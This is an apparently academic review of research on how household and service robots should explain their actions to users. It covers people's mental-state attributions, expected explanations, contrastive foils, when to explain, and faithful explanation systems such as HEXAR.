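Maartje de Graaf and Malle tested whether people explain robots' behaviour in the same way as humans'. In their preparatory studies, participants read descriptions of behaviour, such as a nurse bringing a big present to a sick boy in hospital. Some participants read only about human actors, and the others only about robots. All of them rated how intentional, desirable and surprising each behaviour was. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which repeats the experiment with language models, asks for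 desirability on a scale from −5 to 5. De Graaf and Malle reported the behaviours that people judged alike for humans and robots separately from those they judged differently. This helps in comparing explanations, because someone who finds a robot's gift more surprising than a nurse's might explain it differently for that reason alone.

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) analysed the wording of people's explanations to find which mental states people attributed to robots, as Datteri (2025) describes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*. Thellman and de Graaf cite the study as evidence that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain robots as to explain humans. However, De Graaf and Malle proposed one category with no obvious human counterpart, for explanations that cite the robot's programming.

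Two years earlier they had given designers a rule, which Papagni and Koeszegi quote with approval. A robot should be able to tell its intentional behaviour from its unintentional behaviour, and should explain the first by reasons and the second by mere causes. The rule fits how people already explain robots, but that is weak evidence about which explanations would give them an accurate M_U.

### What people expect three household robots to say

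A robot's appearance may also affect whether its user expects reasons or mechanical causes. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness in a standard database. The small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, scores 97. Each participant read about 10 household actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one.

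The researchers sorted the 1,800 answers into categories. They counted an answer as anthropomorphic if it implied a human mental capacity. Then they correlated the number of answers in each category with the robot's human likeness:

| Category | Example from a participant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropomorphic, all** | | **0.18** |
| Thinking | The robot knows the user's temperature preferences. | 0.13 |
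| Desire | "To keep the plant healthy" | 0.06 |
| Perception | "The fridge was empty" | 0.08 |
| **Non-anthropomorphic, all** | | **−0.19** |
| Instruction | Somebody programmed it to separate lights and darks. | −0.13 |
| Regular event | It was a regular meal time. | 0.07 |
| **Technical source** | It had a link to the user's smartwatch. | **−0.16** |

Only the correlations in bold were statistically significant. Participants almost never cited feelings (four answers) or a choice between alternatives (two answers), although the scheme included both categories.

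Most explanations were anthropomorphic for all three robots, and the share rose slightly with human likeness, from 64% for the Toyota robot to 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Participants were also less likely to expect a more human-like robot to say that the user had told it to do something (−0.16), while references to programming stayed about the same. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may find such a robot eerie, or may be reluctant to treat it as a tool. They call the study exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. With about 20 correlations and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. Only one robot represented each level of human likeness, so size or apparent gender could also account for part of the effect.

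The coding deserves more caution than the statistics. "The fridge was empty" counts as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the refrigerator, but the sentence doesn't mention a mind, and a technician could say it about a machine with a camera. An answer that darkness had triggered the robot's sensors, by contrast, counts as technical. The high baseline therefore shows that people expect a robot to talk about goals and circumstances, but it is weaker evidence about whether they expect it to talk about its thoughts. Kopecka and Such also point out that the explanation people expect might not be the one they prefer or find most useful.

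### Teaching users how the robot works

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that robots should not act like people, because this encourages users to rely on what they know about people, which doesn't help when something goes wrong. In their experiment, a robot called Johnny learned the names of objects such as a cup. Johnny recognised objects only by black markers attached to them, accepted only exact phrases and followed a fixed sequence of steps. In three videos, a person broke one of these constraints. For instance, the person said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", and Johnny replied only that something had gone wrong.

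The researchers analysed answers from 122 people in the United States, divided into four groups. One group first watched an instruction video about Johnny's hardware and software. Another saw a live display alongside each interaction, showing the camera image, the speech Johnny had recognised and an icon for its current step. A third got both, and the baseline group got neither. Everyone then tried to explain what had gone wrong.

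Across the three videos, only the group with both the instruction video and the display explained significantly more failures than the baseline group. Hindemith and colleagues suggest that people who had only the instruction video couldn't see what state Johnny was in, while people who had only the display didn't know how to read it. Participants who explained all three failures rated Johnny as less human-like and easier to use than did those who explained none. How much participants generally liked dealing with technology made no difference to their success.

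This is good evidence that ordinary users can learn from technical information, but much weaker evidence against talk of beliefs, because no group received the same information in everyday mental terms. A narrator who said "Johnny can only see the markers" might have taught people just as much. Even the instruction video didn't entirely avoid mental terms. Its makers had ruled out saying that the robot "hears" the user, but in one frame they still say that Johnny "knows" each marker's ID.

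A fair test would keep the behaviour and the facts the same and change only the wording. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, describe a platform that partly does this. A language model explains the same behaviour of a simulated robot in terms of the robot's mental states, purposes or mechanism.

### What a listener adds to "I thought"

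One argument for explaining a robot's actions through its beliefs is that such explanations convey a lot in few words. Thellman and Ziemke quote John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who argued in 1979 that a brief statement of a machine's condition may require "ascribing mental qualities" or something with the same structure. If a robot says "I thought the refrigerator was empty", the user can predict a good deal about what it will do. For example, it should turn around if they tell it there is a can behind the milk. If it says "The object detector returned no match", the user has to work out how the detector affects the robot's choices.

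However, the user may predict too much. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people can explain a robot's behaviour only if they can judge what it knows from what it perceives, and most people don't know how a robot perceives. In a 2019 paper, they imagine a busy street with three robots. The first can detect objects behind walls, the second can't see through glass, and the third has senses like a human's. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from their own view of the street and adjust it for each robot, which takes effort and may go wrong.

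A robot that says it thought the refrigerator was empty may have run its detector on a single image taken the previous evening, and the detector may have checked only for cans. Unless the robot explains this, the user will understand the statement as they would if a person had made it, and assume that the robot looked along the shelves, recognised what was there and expects to find no milk either.

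People also credit robots with beliefs about other people's beliefs. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched someone try to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of the participants attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly act on beliefs about objects and have no working theory of other minds. The participants who made this mistake were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

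Hindemith and colleagues conclude that robots shouldn't encourage people to attribute minds to them. They cite a study in which adults preferred a robot to explain its actions by its goals, and object that such explanations create unrealistic expectations of its cognitive abilities. Excessive expectations can also lead to overtrust. But avoiding mental verbs wouldn't stop people from attributing minds to robots, since many do so after just watching one move. Designers have more control over whether the robot corrects mistaken attributions.

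### Tying belief words to the robot's model

One reply to Hindemith and colleagues is that a designer can give mental words a fixed meaning in M_R:

- The robot *believes* p if p is true in the current state of M_R and the planner relies on it.
- The robot *wants* g if g is part of its goal, G.
- The robot *intends* a if a is a remaining step of the plan it is carrying out.

Some robots already store items under these headings, including the belief-desire-intention robots in the dishwasher-loading experiment. With these definitions, an engineer can check the claim "I thought the refrigerator was empty" against the robot's records. The claim also describes the facts at the level where the robot made its decision, because the detector's result affected the choice only by changing what M_R recorded about the can.

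A standard planner treats any fact missing from the current state as false. If "there is a can in the refrigerator" is missing, the robot may have looked and found none, or it may never have looked. People would say "I thought it was empty" in the first case and "I didn't know there was one" in the second. A robot that can't tell these cases apart will sometimes give the wrong explanation, so its designers should have it record which places it has checked.

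Fixed meanings can also justify some attributions that look naive. A robot that maintains est(M_U) has information about what its user believes. If it says, "I thought you knew that your brother had drunk it", an engineer can check that claim too. Pepper presumably had no such record of what the person with the cups believed, so a similar sentence from Pepper would have been false.

This reply helps less with a learned system such as a vision-language-action model, which may have no readable entry for the can. An engineer can still say that the robot acts as if the refrigerator were empty, but that only summarises its behaviour and doesn't independently explain it.

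### What belief talk says about robot minds

A robot that says "I thought" may seem to claim that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that are easy to confuse: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict the robots' behaviour. An answer to one does not settle the others. People watching a cartoon say that Donald Duck is chasing Chip and Dale because he is angry that they are stealing his popcorn, without supposing that a drawing has feelings. Likewise, a person may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny, when asked, that it has a mind.

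Dennett held that calling the states "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" makes no difference to the prediction. On that view, the robot's sentence implies that it had a state representing the refrigerator as empty, that this state guided its choice, and that evidence of a can would change it. The sentence does not imply that the robot experiences anything. "I was worried you would be thirsty" would need much more support, and feelings were rare in Kopecka and Such's data, which suggests that users wouldn't miss such explanations.

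It is unclear whether listeners hear the sentence in this modest sense. Datteri notes that few experiments have set out to study whether people believe robots really have minds, possibly because researchers influenced by Dennett thought the question unimportant. Thellman, Datteri and Ziemke (2026) measured this in a pilot study with 66 people. Their questionnaire distinguishes realists, anti-realists and agnostics about robot minds. It asks separately about today's robots and about robots in principle, then checks whether people change their answers after reflection.

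Until more is known, a robot can often avoid the issue by not using mental verbs. In an experiment that Thellman and Ziemke describe, people given the choice preferred to say that a robot "identified" the location of a box rather than that it "knew" the location. Similarly, a robot can say "I found no can in the refrigerator". This is as short as the sentence with "thought", and it lets the user know that the robot checked without raising the question of whether the robot has a mind.

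### When each idiom serves the user

When a robot chose an action and carried it out as planned, a reason is usually the better explanation because it gives the user the fact or goal that led to the choice. Connecting the reason to the action also helps. *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020) tested robot behaviours that people saw as intentional. Stating the action or the reason alone made the behaviour easier to understand, with similar effects, but a causal explanation that combined the two worked better than either. An example of this form is "I'm going to the pantry because I found no can in the refrigerator."

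A robot should explain an unintended event by its cause. If it drops the can it was carrying to the user, it should say "my gripper slipped", because "I wanted to put it down" would be false. A planning robot can recognize an unintended event by comparing what happened with the effects that M_R predicted for the step it was performing. Here, M_R did not predict that the can would end up on the floor. Explaining a foreseen side effect can involve both a reason and a cause. M_R may predict that opening the freezer will let cold air out, but the robot doesn't open the door for that purpose. It can say that it opened the freezer to get ice and that the cold air escaped as a result.

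Some failures need to be explained by both a reason and a mechanical cause. If the camera missed the can behind the milk, the robot still went to the pantry on purpose, because it believed there was no can in the refrigerator. But a fault in perception caused that belief. The robot can explain both by saying, "I found no can in the refrigerator, but my camera can't see behind the milk." Without the second half, the user might conclude that somebody had taken the can.

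Technical detail is most useful when the user has to do something differently. If Johnny had said "I didn't understand you", the person might have repeated "It is a cup" more slowly and loudly. Saying "I only recognise sentences that begin with 'This is'" would have solved the problem. Robots that look very human may need to give such explanations more often. Kopecka and Such suggest using less anthropomorphic explanations where users are likely to overestimate a robot's perception or understanding. These users would then get a different kind of explanation from the one they expect.

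The user doesn't always know which kind of answer to ask for. Papagni and Koeszegi discuss a care robot that advises an elderly person to rest. The person can't tell whether the robot has noticed something or is malfunctioning. If the robot explains that it measured a fast pulse and heavy breathing, the person can understand the advice as an attempt to help, even though the explanation consists of sensor readings. Papagni and Koeszegi warn that an explanation can sound plausible and still rest on a false premise, such as a wrong reading. The person can check a claim about their pulse by counting it themselves, but they would have no way to test "I thought you looked tired."

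## Working out what the user is asking, and whether to speak

Before explaining an action, a robot has to determine whether the user wants an explanation and which alternative they are comparing the action with. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered that banks are where the money is. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) points out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

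### What people would ask a household robot

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (October 2025) is a dataset of 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding laundry or frying shrimp, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down what they would want to ask the robot and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for a robot to be able to answer. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

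| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "Did you power off the washing machine?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| State of the home | 8.1% | "What items do we have to make a meal?" |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" |
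| How the robot knew | 6.4% | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" |

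Participants rated questions about possible problems as most important, with an average of 4.01. Why-questions came second from last at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53, even though the field mostly studies "why". But no category averaged below 3.5, and the videos mostly showed robots doing their jobs without problems. People who have seen nothing puzzling have little reason to care about "why", so the ranking is weak evidence about what matters to a user who has just watched the robot walk past the refrigerator.

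People's questions also depended on how they had learned about the robot's work. Details of what it did made up 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, which already showed the details. Among the 76 participants who rated their experience with robots as low, 23.3% of questions were about details of what the robot did and 9.8% were about the state of the home, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% among the other 24. The more experienced group asked more often how the robot would handle difficulties and how it made decisions. These differences are tentative because that group was so small, but they suggest that a newcomer may simply want to know something about the home, such as whether there is any cold drink left.

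Users sometimes ask a question to get the robot to do something rather than to get information. One participant asked whether the robot wasn't afraid that a plate would fall off the counter. The participant may have wanted the robot's assessment, or wanted it to move the plate. "Why are you going to the pantry?" can also be a complaint, and even a good explanation won't satisfy a user who means "come back".

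### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of people and robots, then said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Four of the videos, which are listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), show the robot succeeding. The other twelve show two cases each of errors, inability, uncertainty, suboptimal behaviour, broken social norms and unforeseen circumstances. In every type of situation except success, an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses. Apologies and requests for help were useful in far fewer situations. Participants' general attitude to robots didn't significantly predict which responses they preferred.

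The equation that Wang and colleagues fitted to the answers in their kitchen experiment also covers people who weren't surprised. With s as the participant's surprise from 1 to 5, it is:

odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30ˢ

This gives a 42% chance that someone who isn't at all surprised wants an explanation, 71% for someone at 2 on the scale and 89% for someone at 3. The figure for unsurprised people is rough, because the 120 answers came from 33 people and the 0.22 could plausibly be anything from 0.07 to 0.70. Participants could also say yes without having to stop cooking to listen.

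How much an explanation helps seems to depend on how people feel about the behaviour. Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* gives further results from *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, in which 97 people watched videos of six surprising behaviours. The explanations made most of the behaviours easier to understand and made three of the four undesirable ones seem more desirable. They had no significant effect on how people judged the desirable ones.

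There is also evidence against offering an explanation. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some got a full explanation of each action, some got one that addressed a particular foil, and some got none. In two of the six scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Explanations that addressed a foil did not have this effect, so the result is stronger evidence against explaining too much than against explaining at all.

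### Noticing that a user is puzzled

A robot could wait for the user to ask for an explanation, but the user may not ask. In another study by Stange and Kopp, participants interacted with a robot that explained itself on request. They hesitated to request explanations even though the researchers had told them to. So we can't reliably predict how often people will ask from what they say they want after watching a video.

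Other signs of confusion are harder to read. *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (2023) describes a user who can't follow what a robot is doing but smiles and looks at it instead of asking. The smile could equally mean she is amused. In *When, What, and How to Explain?*, Wachowiak is exploring whether eye gaze can show that a user is confused and what has confused them.

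The robot can also try to predict whether an action will surprise the user before it acts. Wang and colleagues propose a very simple est(M_U). For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains the action and adds it to the set. Suppose the user expects the robot to go to the refrigerator when asked for a drink. The first time the robot goes to the pantry instead, it explains itself. The next time it says nothing, because "go to the pantry" is now in the set. The robot can keep separate sets for each user, so that someone who missed the first explanation still gets one.

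This method records which actions the robot has explained, but not the reasons for them. If the robot goes to the pantry next week because the refrigerator door is jammed, it will stay silent, although the user needs to know about the door.

A second algorithm picks the content. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, then lists the coming actions up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. This works well for the robot that opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups, because the explanation is simply that the door is closed and the robot is going over to open it. It works less well for the pantry plan. If the only condition is that the refrigerator has no can, no action in that plan changes it, so the algorithm lists every remaining step. Wang and colleagues' own participants rated explanations with a redundant action slightly lower than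 those without one (4.06 against 4.38). Wang and colleagues have tested the two algorithms only in a simulated prototype, without users.

### Filling in the missing half of the question

Even a user who does ask usually leaves something out. In the question dataset, only 28% of why-questions named an alternative. "Why did you go to the pantry?" has at least four readings:

| What the user is contrasting | The alternative in mind | A suitable answer |
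|---|---|---|
| The place | Going to the refrigerator | "Your brother drank the cold can." |
| The timing | Going after the washing-up | "You're leaving in ten minutes." |
| The agent | Letting the brother go | "He's out." |
| The goal | Carrying on with the laundry | "You asked me for a drink." |

Speakers often use stress to show which of these readings they mean, as in "Why did *you* go to the pantry?" A robot that converts speech to plain text before interpreting it loses this information.

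A robot also has to know which event the question is about. The first version of Stange and Kopp's system could explain only what the robot was doing at that moment, but in a user study people also asked about earlier behaviour. The researchers then added a component that picks out the verb and any time expression in the question and searches the robot's memory for the best match. If the robot has made two trips to the pantry, a phrase like "this morning" can identify which one the user means.

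Some philosophers and psychologists offer default foils. *A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2021) describes an interpreter that turns every request into "why this fact rather than that foil?" If the user names no foil, the interpreter could use the fact's negation or whatever normally happens. In the kitchen example, the negation gives "rather than not going to the pantry", which invites the unhelpful answer that the user wanted a drink. The normal case gives the refrigerator, which is right for this user but would be wrong for someone whose drinks always come from the pantry and who is puzzled by the timing.

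Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer a why-question's foil, the unstated alternative to what happened. They wrote 15 short vignettes and divided 200 people into four groups. One group read a why-question about each vignette and chose what the questioner meant from three options. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils (0.82), ahead of closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58).

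One of the vignettes, about a hot room, shows the difference between looking forward and looking back. Frank would like cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, the natural alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

A robot can't copy this method directly, because the participants were told to assume that the questioner knew what they knew. A user puzzled by the robot usually knows something different. If the robot looks for alternatives in M_R, it will rule out the refrigerator, which M_R lists as empty. It might settle on the corner shop and explain that the pantry is nearer. It should look for alternatives in est(M_U), where the refrigerator still holds a can. The robot can therefore recover the foil only as reliably as it can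 estimate what the user believes.

Language models can still get the foil wrong. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four of them. Llama 3.1 70B chose the foil that most people chose in 12 of the 15, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small models in 6 and 5. Newer models may do better, but a household robot may have to run a small one.

When several foils remain possible, Winikoff's method is to answer them all. If E(X, f) is the set of factors that explain action X rather than foil f, and VF(X) is the set of valid foils, then the answer is every factor that appears for at least one of them:

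E(X, ?) = ⋃ E(X, f), for all f in VF(X)

A foil f is valid if, when the agent did X, it was choosing between options and could have chosen another one that began with f. If the robot went to the pantry, the foils might be the refrigerator and the corner shop, so it would say that the refrigerator has no can and that the shop is farther away. This answer gives the user the information they need, but also some they don't.

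An explanation can be much shorter if the robot knows the foil, meaning the alternative the user has in mind. In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches coffee from a staff kitchen. The full explanation of why it took its own staff card has six factors, including that a colleague called Ann isn't in her office. If the user asks "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?", the answer needs only two factors, that the agent has a card and that it prefers using its own.

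If the robot guesses the wrong foil (the alternative the user has in mind), its explanation can leave out what the user wanted to know. In one scenario, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, and left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that many of them had never considered throwing the pancake. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users state the foil themselves, and Besch and Gerstenberg say much the same about chatbots. When two readings of a question would lead to quite different answers, asking "Do you mean instead of the refrigerator?" is quicker than answering both at length.

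### When the user expected a different path

The foil is easy to state when it is a refrigerator, but much harder when the user expected the robot's arm to move differently. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built prototypes that answer "why trajectory A rather than B?" A trajectory gives the position of the robot's joints at each moment. The planner looks for one that reaches the target and minimizes an objective function while meeting constraints such as avoiding collisions.

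In one simulated task, a robot reaches for a handle from the side, and a hypothetical user asks why it didn't approach from the front. The researchers drew trajectory B by setting two points for it to pass through, and chose them so that the robot would bump into an object. Since B is impossible, the planner searches for a possible trajectory C close to it:

C = the ξ that minimises cost(ξ) + α Σₜ ‖ξ(t) − B(t)‖², subject to all constraints

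Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and α sets how strongly the search favours trajectories near B. The robot then says that B isn't feasible, asks whether the user means C, and adds that A has a lower cost than C. If A's cost isn't lower, the robot says that its planner would have needed a starting guess nearer to C.

This is a sensible way to handle a question that has no exact answer. But "A costs less" explains little more than "it maximised my reward", and Brandão and colleagues accept that the user may also need to know what causes the difference in cost. The cause might be an obstacle, a joint limit or the length of the arm.

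The user may also be right. In another simulation, a user asks why the robot didn't go round the left of a table. The planner had stopped after 10 seconds, but it finds a route like the user's when given 30. An honest answer is that the robot ran out of time to plan. A system that assumes every puzzled user has a false belief would wrongly treat this user as mistaken.

Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Their median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each method, compared with 4 for how well the planners they already used explained failure. These ratings are of different things and come from experts, so they don't show that a person at home would be satisfied. The researchers also say that setting points for each joint isn't feasible for most users.

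Task planners can work with a less complete foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the foil as a constraint. The robot adds "take a can from the refrigerator" to its planning problem and plans again. It finds no such plan in M_R, which indicates that the missing can is the obstacle. However, the method assumes that the user already knows the robot's model, so a robot using it in the kitchen would still have to work out that the user doesn't know the can is missing.

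### Speak first, wait, or do what the user expects

A designer can have the robot explain its actions without being asked, which helps people who are puzzled but won't ask. It also lets the robot speak before the user interferes or goes to check the refrigerator. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, recruited 85 people to judge scenes of a robot folding and moving clothes. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, and detailed ones given when the robot changed its plan came second. But the robot has to guess when the user is surprised and by what, and if it often guesses wrong, people may stop listening.

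A robot that waits to be asked avoids needless talk, and the wording of the question helps it identify the foil (the alternative the user has in mind). Waiting works well when the robot's surprising actions are harmless and its users are comfortable asking. A button may help users who hesitate to ask, though pressing it gives the robot even less information about the foil than asking "why?" does. Waiting works poorly if the user might act on a false belief in the meantime.

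The robot can also avoid surprising the user. Stange and Kopp describe a system by Chakraborti and colleagues that can either take the path the user expects or take a different one and explain it. If the pantry and the refrigerator both hold cold cans and the user expects the robot to go to the refrigerator, it may as well go there, even if the pantry is one step closer. The extra step is less trouble than a conversation, and taking the expected path works even with a user who is in another room or doesn't speak the robot's language.

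A robot can't always behave as its user expects, because the expected plan may be worse or impossible. A robot that picked up the cups first, as its user expected, would arrive at a closed dishwasher with its hands full. If the refrigerator is empty, the robot could still open the door on its way to the pantry so that the user sees the bare shelf. This makes the reason visible but requires a detour, and the user may wrongly conclude that the robot hadn't known the can was gone.

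These choices combine well. The robot can follow the expected plan when the difference is small, and otherwise say one short sentence as it sets off and let the user ask for more. Stange and Kopp's robot worked partly in this way. It gave its intention or action first, then a fuller causal explanation if the user asked. In the kitchen, "I'm getting your drink from the pantry" may be enough. If the user replies, "But there's one in the fridge," the robot learns that the foil is getting the drink from the fridge.

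## Making sure the answer matches what produced the action

By now the robot has determined that the user is asking why it went to the pantry and not the refrigerator. Many explanations could account for the trip. The brother may have drunk the cold can, the refrigerator door may be jammed, or somebody may have asked the robot last week to use up the cans in the pantry. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare this to fitting a function to a single data point. Infinitely many functions fit the point, and infinitely many explanations fit a decision, but only one explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Researchers call that match faithfulness. Nobody can check it just by watching the robot, and the robot can check it only if it has kept the right records.

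### What the robot has to record

Suppose the robot fetches the drink at noon, somebody restocks the refrigerator at three, and the user asks about the trip in the evening. M_R now contains six cold cans, so if the robot answers from its current model, it will find no reason for what it did. It needs a record of the state it used to make the choice, and the time of each action so that it can find that state. It should also record where each belief came from, such as a camera image taken at 11:58, in case the user asks how it missed a can behind the milk.

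The rejected options matter too. The planner ruled out the refrigerator because there was no can in it, and the corner shop because it was too far away. If the robot stores only the chosen plan, it has to reconstruct those comparisons later, perhaps with updated software.

A record of what happened still can't answer every question. Marfil and colleagues sort questions by a "ladder of causation", which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs:

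- Association, P(y | x): how likely y is, given that the robot has observed x.
- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z): how likely y is if somebody makes x true and the robot then observes z.
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

| Rung | A question in the kitchen | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | "Is the refrigerator usually empty when you go to the pantry?" | A log of events |
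| Intervention | "What will you do if I put a can in the refrigerator now?" | A model of how its choices depend on the facts |
| Counterfactual | "Would you have gone to the refrigerator if my brother had left the can?" | The same model, plus the state at the time of the choice |

The log might show that the robot goes to the pantry on most Saturdays. But the brother is home on Saturdays, so the log can't separate the effect of the day from that of the missing can. The robot needs a model in which it can change one and keep the other fixed. A planning robot already has such a model. It can add the can to the recorded state, run its planner again and see whether the planner now chooses the refrigerator. This is strong evidence because the same planner made the original choice, as long as it hasn't been changed since and doesn't choose at random.

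Marfil and colleagues place six of the nine robot systems in their comparison on the middle rung and only three on the top. One of those three deals with controllers that people can't read. Its designers train a simpler model, a kind of decision tree, to imitate the controller. They use the tree to find a slightly different situation, then check what the real controller would do there, so the action in the answer comes from the controller itself.

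Sometimes a robot has to explain an event that it didn't predict either. Marfil and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops the box it is carrying when it hits a pothole it hadn't detected. They propose that the robot list possible causes, simulate the event with each one, and keep the cause whose simulated sensor readings best match the real ones. The chosen cause is still a hypothesis, because a kerb might have caused the same jolt.

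### Introspection and rationalisation

Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by their source. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, and its parts keep the meaning they had in that process. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside the process, such as from a program that knows no more than any other observer. Many explanations fall between these two types. Any computer can give a trivial introspective explanation by printing out its memory, but nobody could use the result.

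Sheh and Monteath also classify explanations by depth. The shallowest, attribute identity, lists the facts that affected the decision: "I considered what was in the refrigerator." Attribute use adds how they affected it: "I only go to the refrigerator if there is a can in it, and I found none." A model explanation traces the decision to training or earlier experience: "You told me last week never to serve warm drinks." They thought researchers were neglecting model explanations. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its operators will want to know what it learned that led to the mistake, because that may help them predict where it will make the same mistake again.

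In their view, however, a service robot that has surprised its user doesn't need introspection. It may be better to give an explanation that the user will understand or accept than a true one, as long as it is plausible wherever the user is likely to see the robot act. People's accounts of their own actions are also often rationalisations, because much human decision-making isn't conscious. A simplified explanation may also help the user predict what the robot will do. A user who believes that the robot avoids the hall when it is crowded will usually be right, even if the real cause is a threshold in its laser readings.

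Sheh and Monteath themselves give much of the argument against this. A rationalisation fits behaviour that people have already seen, and in general they can only find out where else it holds by testing it. Sheh and Monteath call it vital to know which kind of explanation one has when correcting faults or predicting a critical system, and they add that end users may be unable to tell. They assign these tasks to other applications, but people at home do them too. If the robot blames the user's brother when the real cause is that its camera can't see behind the milk, the user will scold the brother and the robot will miss the next can too. Users also tend to ask for explanations when the robot has done something unusual, which is when a rationalisation fitted to its usual behaviour is least reliable. For a planning robot, a rationalisation also saves little effort, because the real reason is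 already in its records.

### Explaining one module at a time

Many robots have separate modules for planning, navigation, speech and other skills. Users don't know which module is responsible, so they ask general questions such as "Why didn't you bring it?" Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, built a system that picks the relevant module and answers with an explainer made for it. They installed it on TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, in a studio apartment. It works in four steps:

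1. A selector retrieves the latest plan and the status of each skill in it.
2. If a skill failed, the selector chooses that skill's explainer. If the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer.
3. If it finds neither problem, a language model reads the question and chooses the explainer that fits best.
4. The selector passes on the task, the statuses and the time window, and the explainer produces the answer.

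Each of the five explainers uses a different technique. The planning explainer uses a language model that reads the user's instruction, the plan and any errors, while the navigation explainer uses one that reads filtered logs. The speech explainer gives a fixed message for the module's one known failure, running out of time. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to find a change that would have led to success, which is an answer from the top rung of the ladder. The explainer for a pizza recommender uses LIME, which ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice.

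LIME is an odd choice if the aim is faithfulness, because the recommender is a decision tree and could give the exact rule it applied. LIME treats the tree as a black box and identifies only which attributes mattered. Love and colleagues deliberately varied the techniques to show that the framework accepts any of them.

The evaluation of HEXAR covered 20 situations, with three versions of the user's instruction and three questions for each, for a total of 180 answers. The researchers set up the problems themselves, for instance by leaving the robot plugged into its charger, so they knew the true causes. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

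| | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The merged version usually found the cause but then added errors. When the robot was charging, the merged version correctly said that charging disables navigation, but it also wrongly gave the plan as a reason the robot skipped the kitchen. The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the exception, the user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room, a trip the planner had left out. The selector passed the question to the navigation explainer, which answered that it didn't have enough information.

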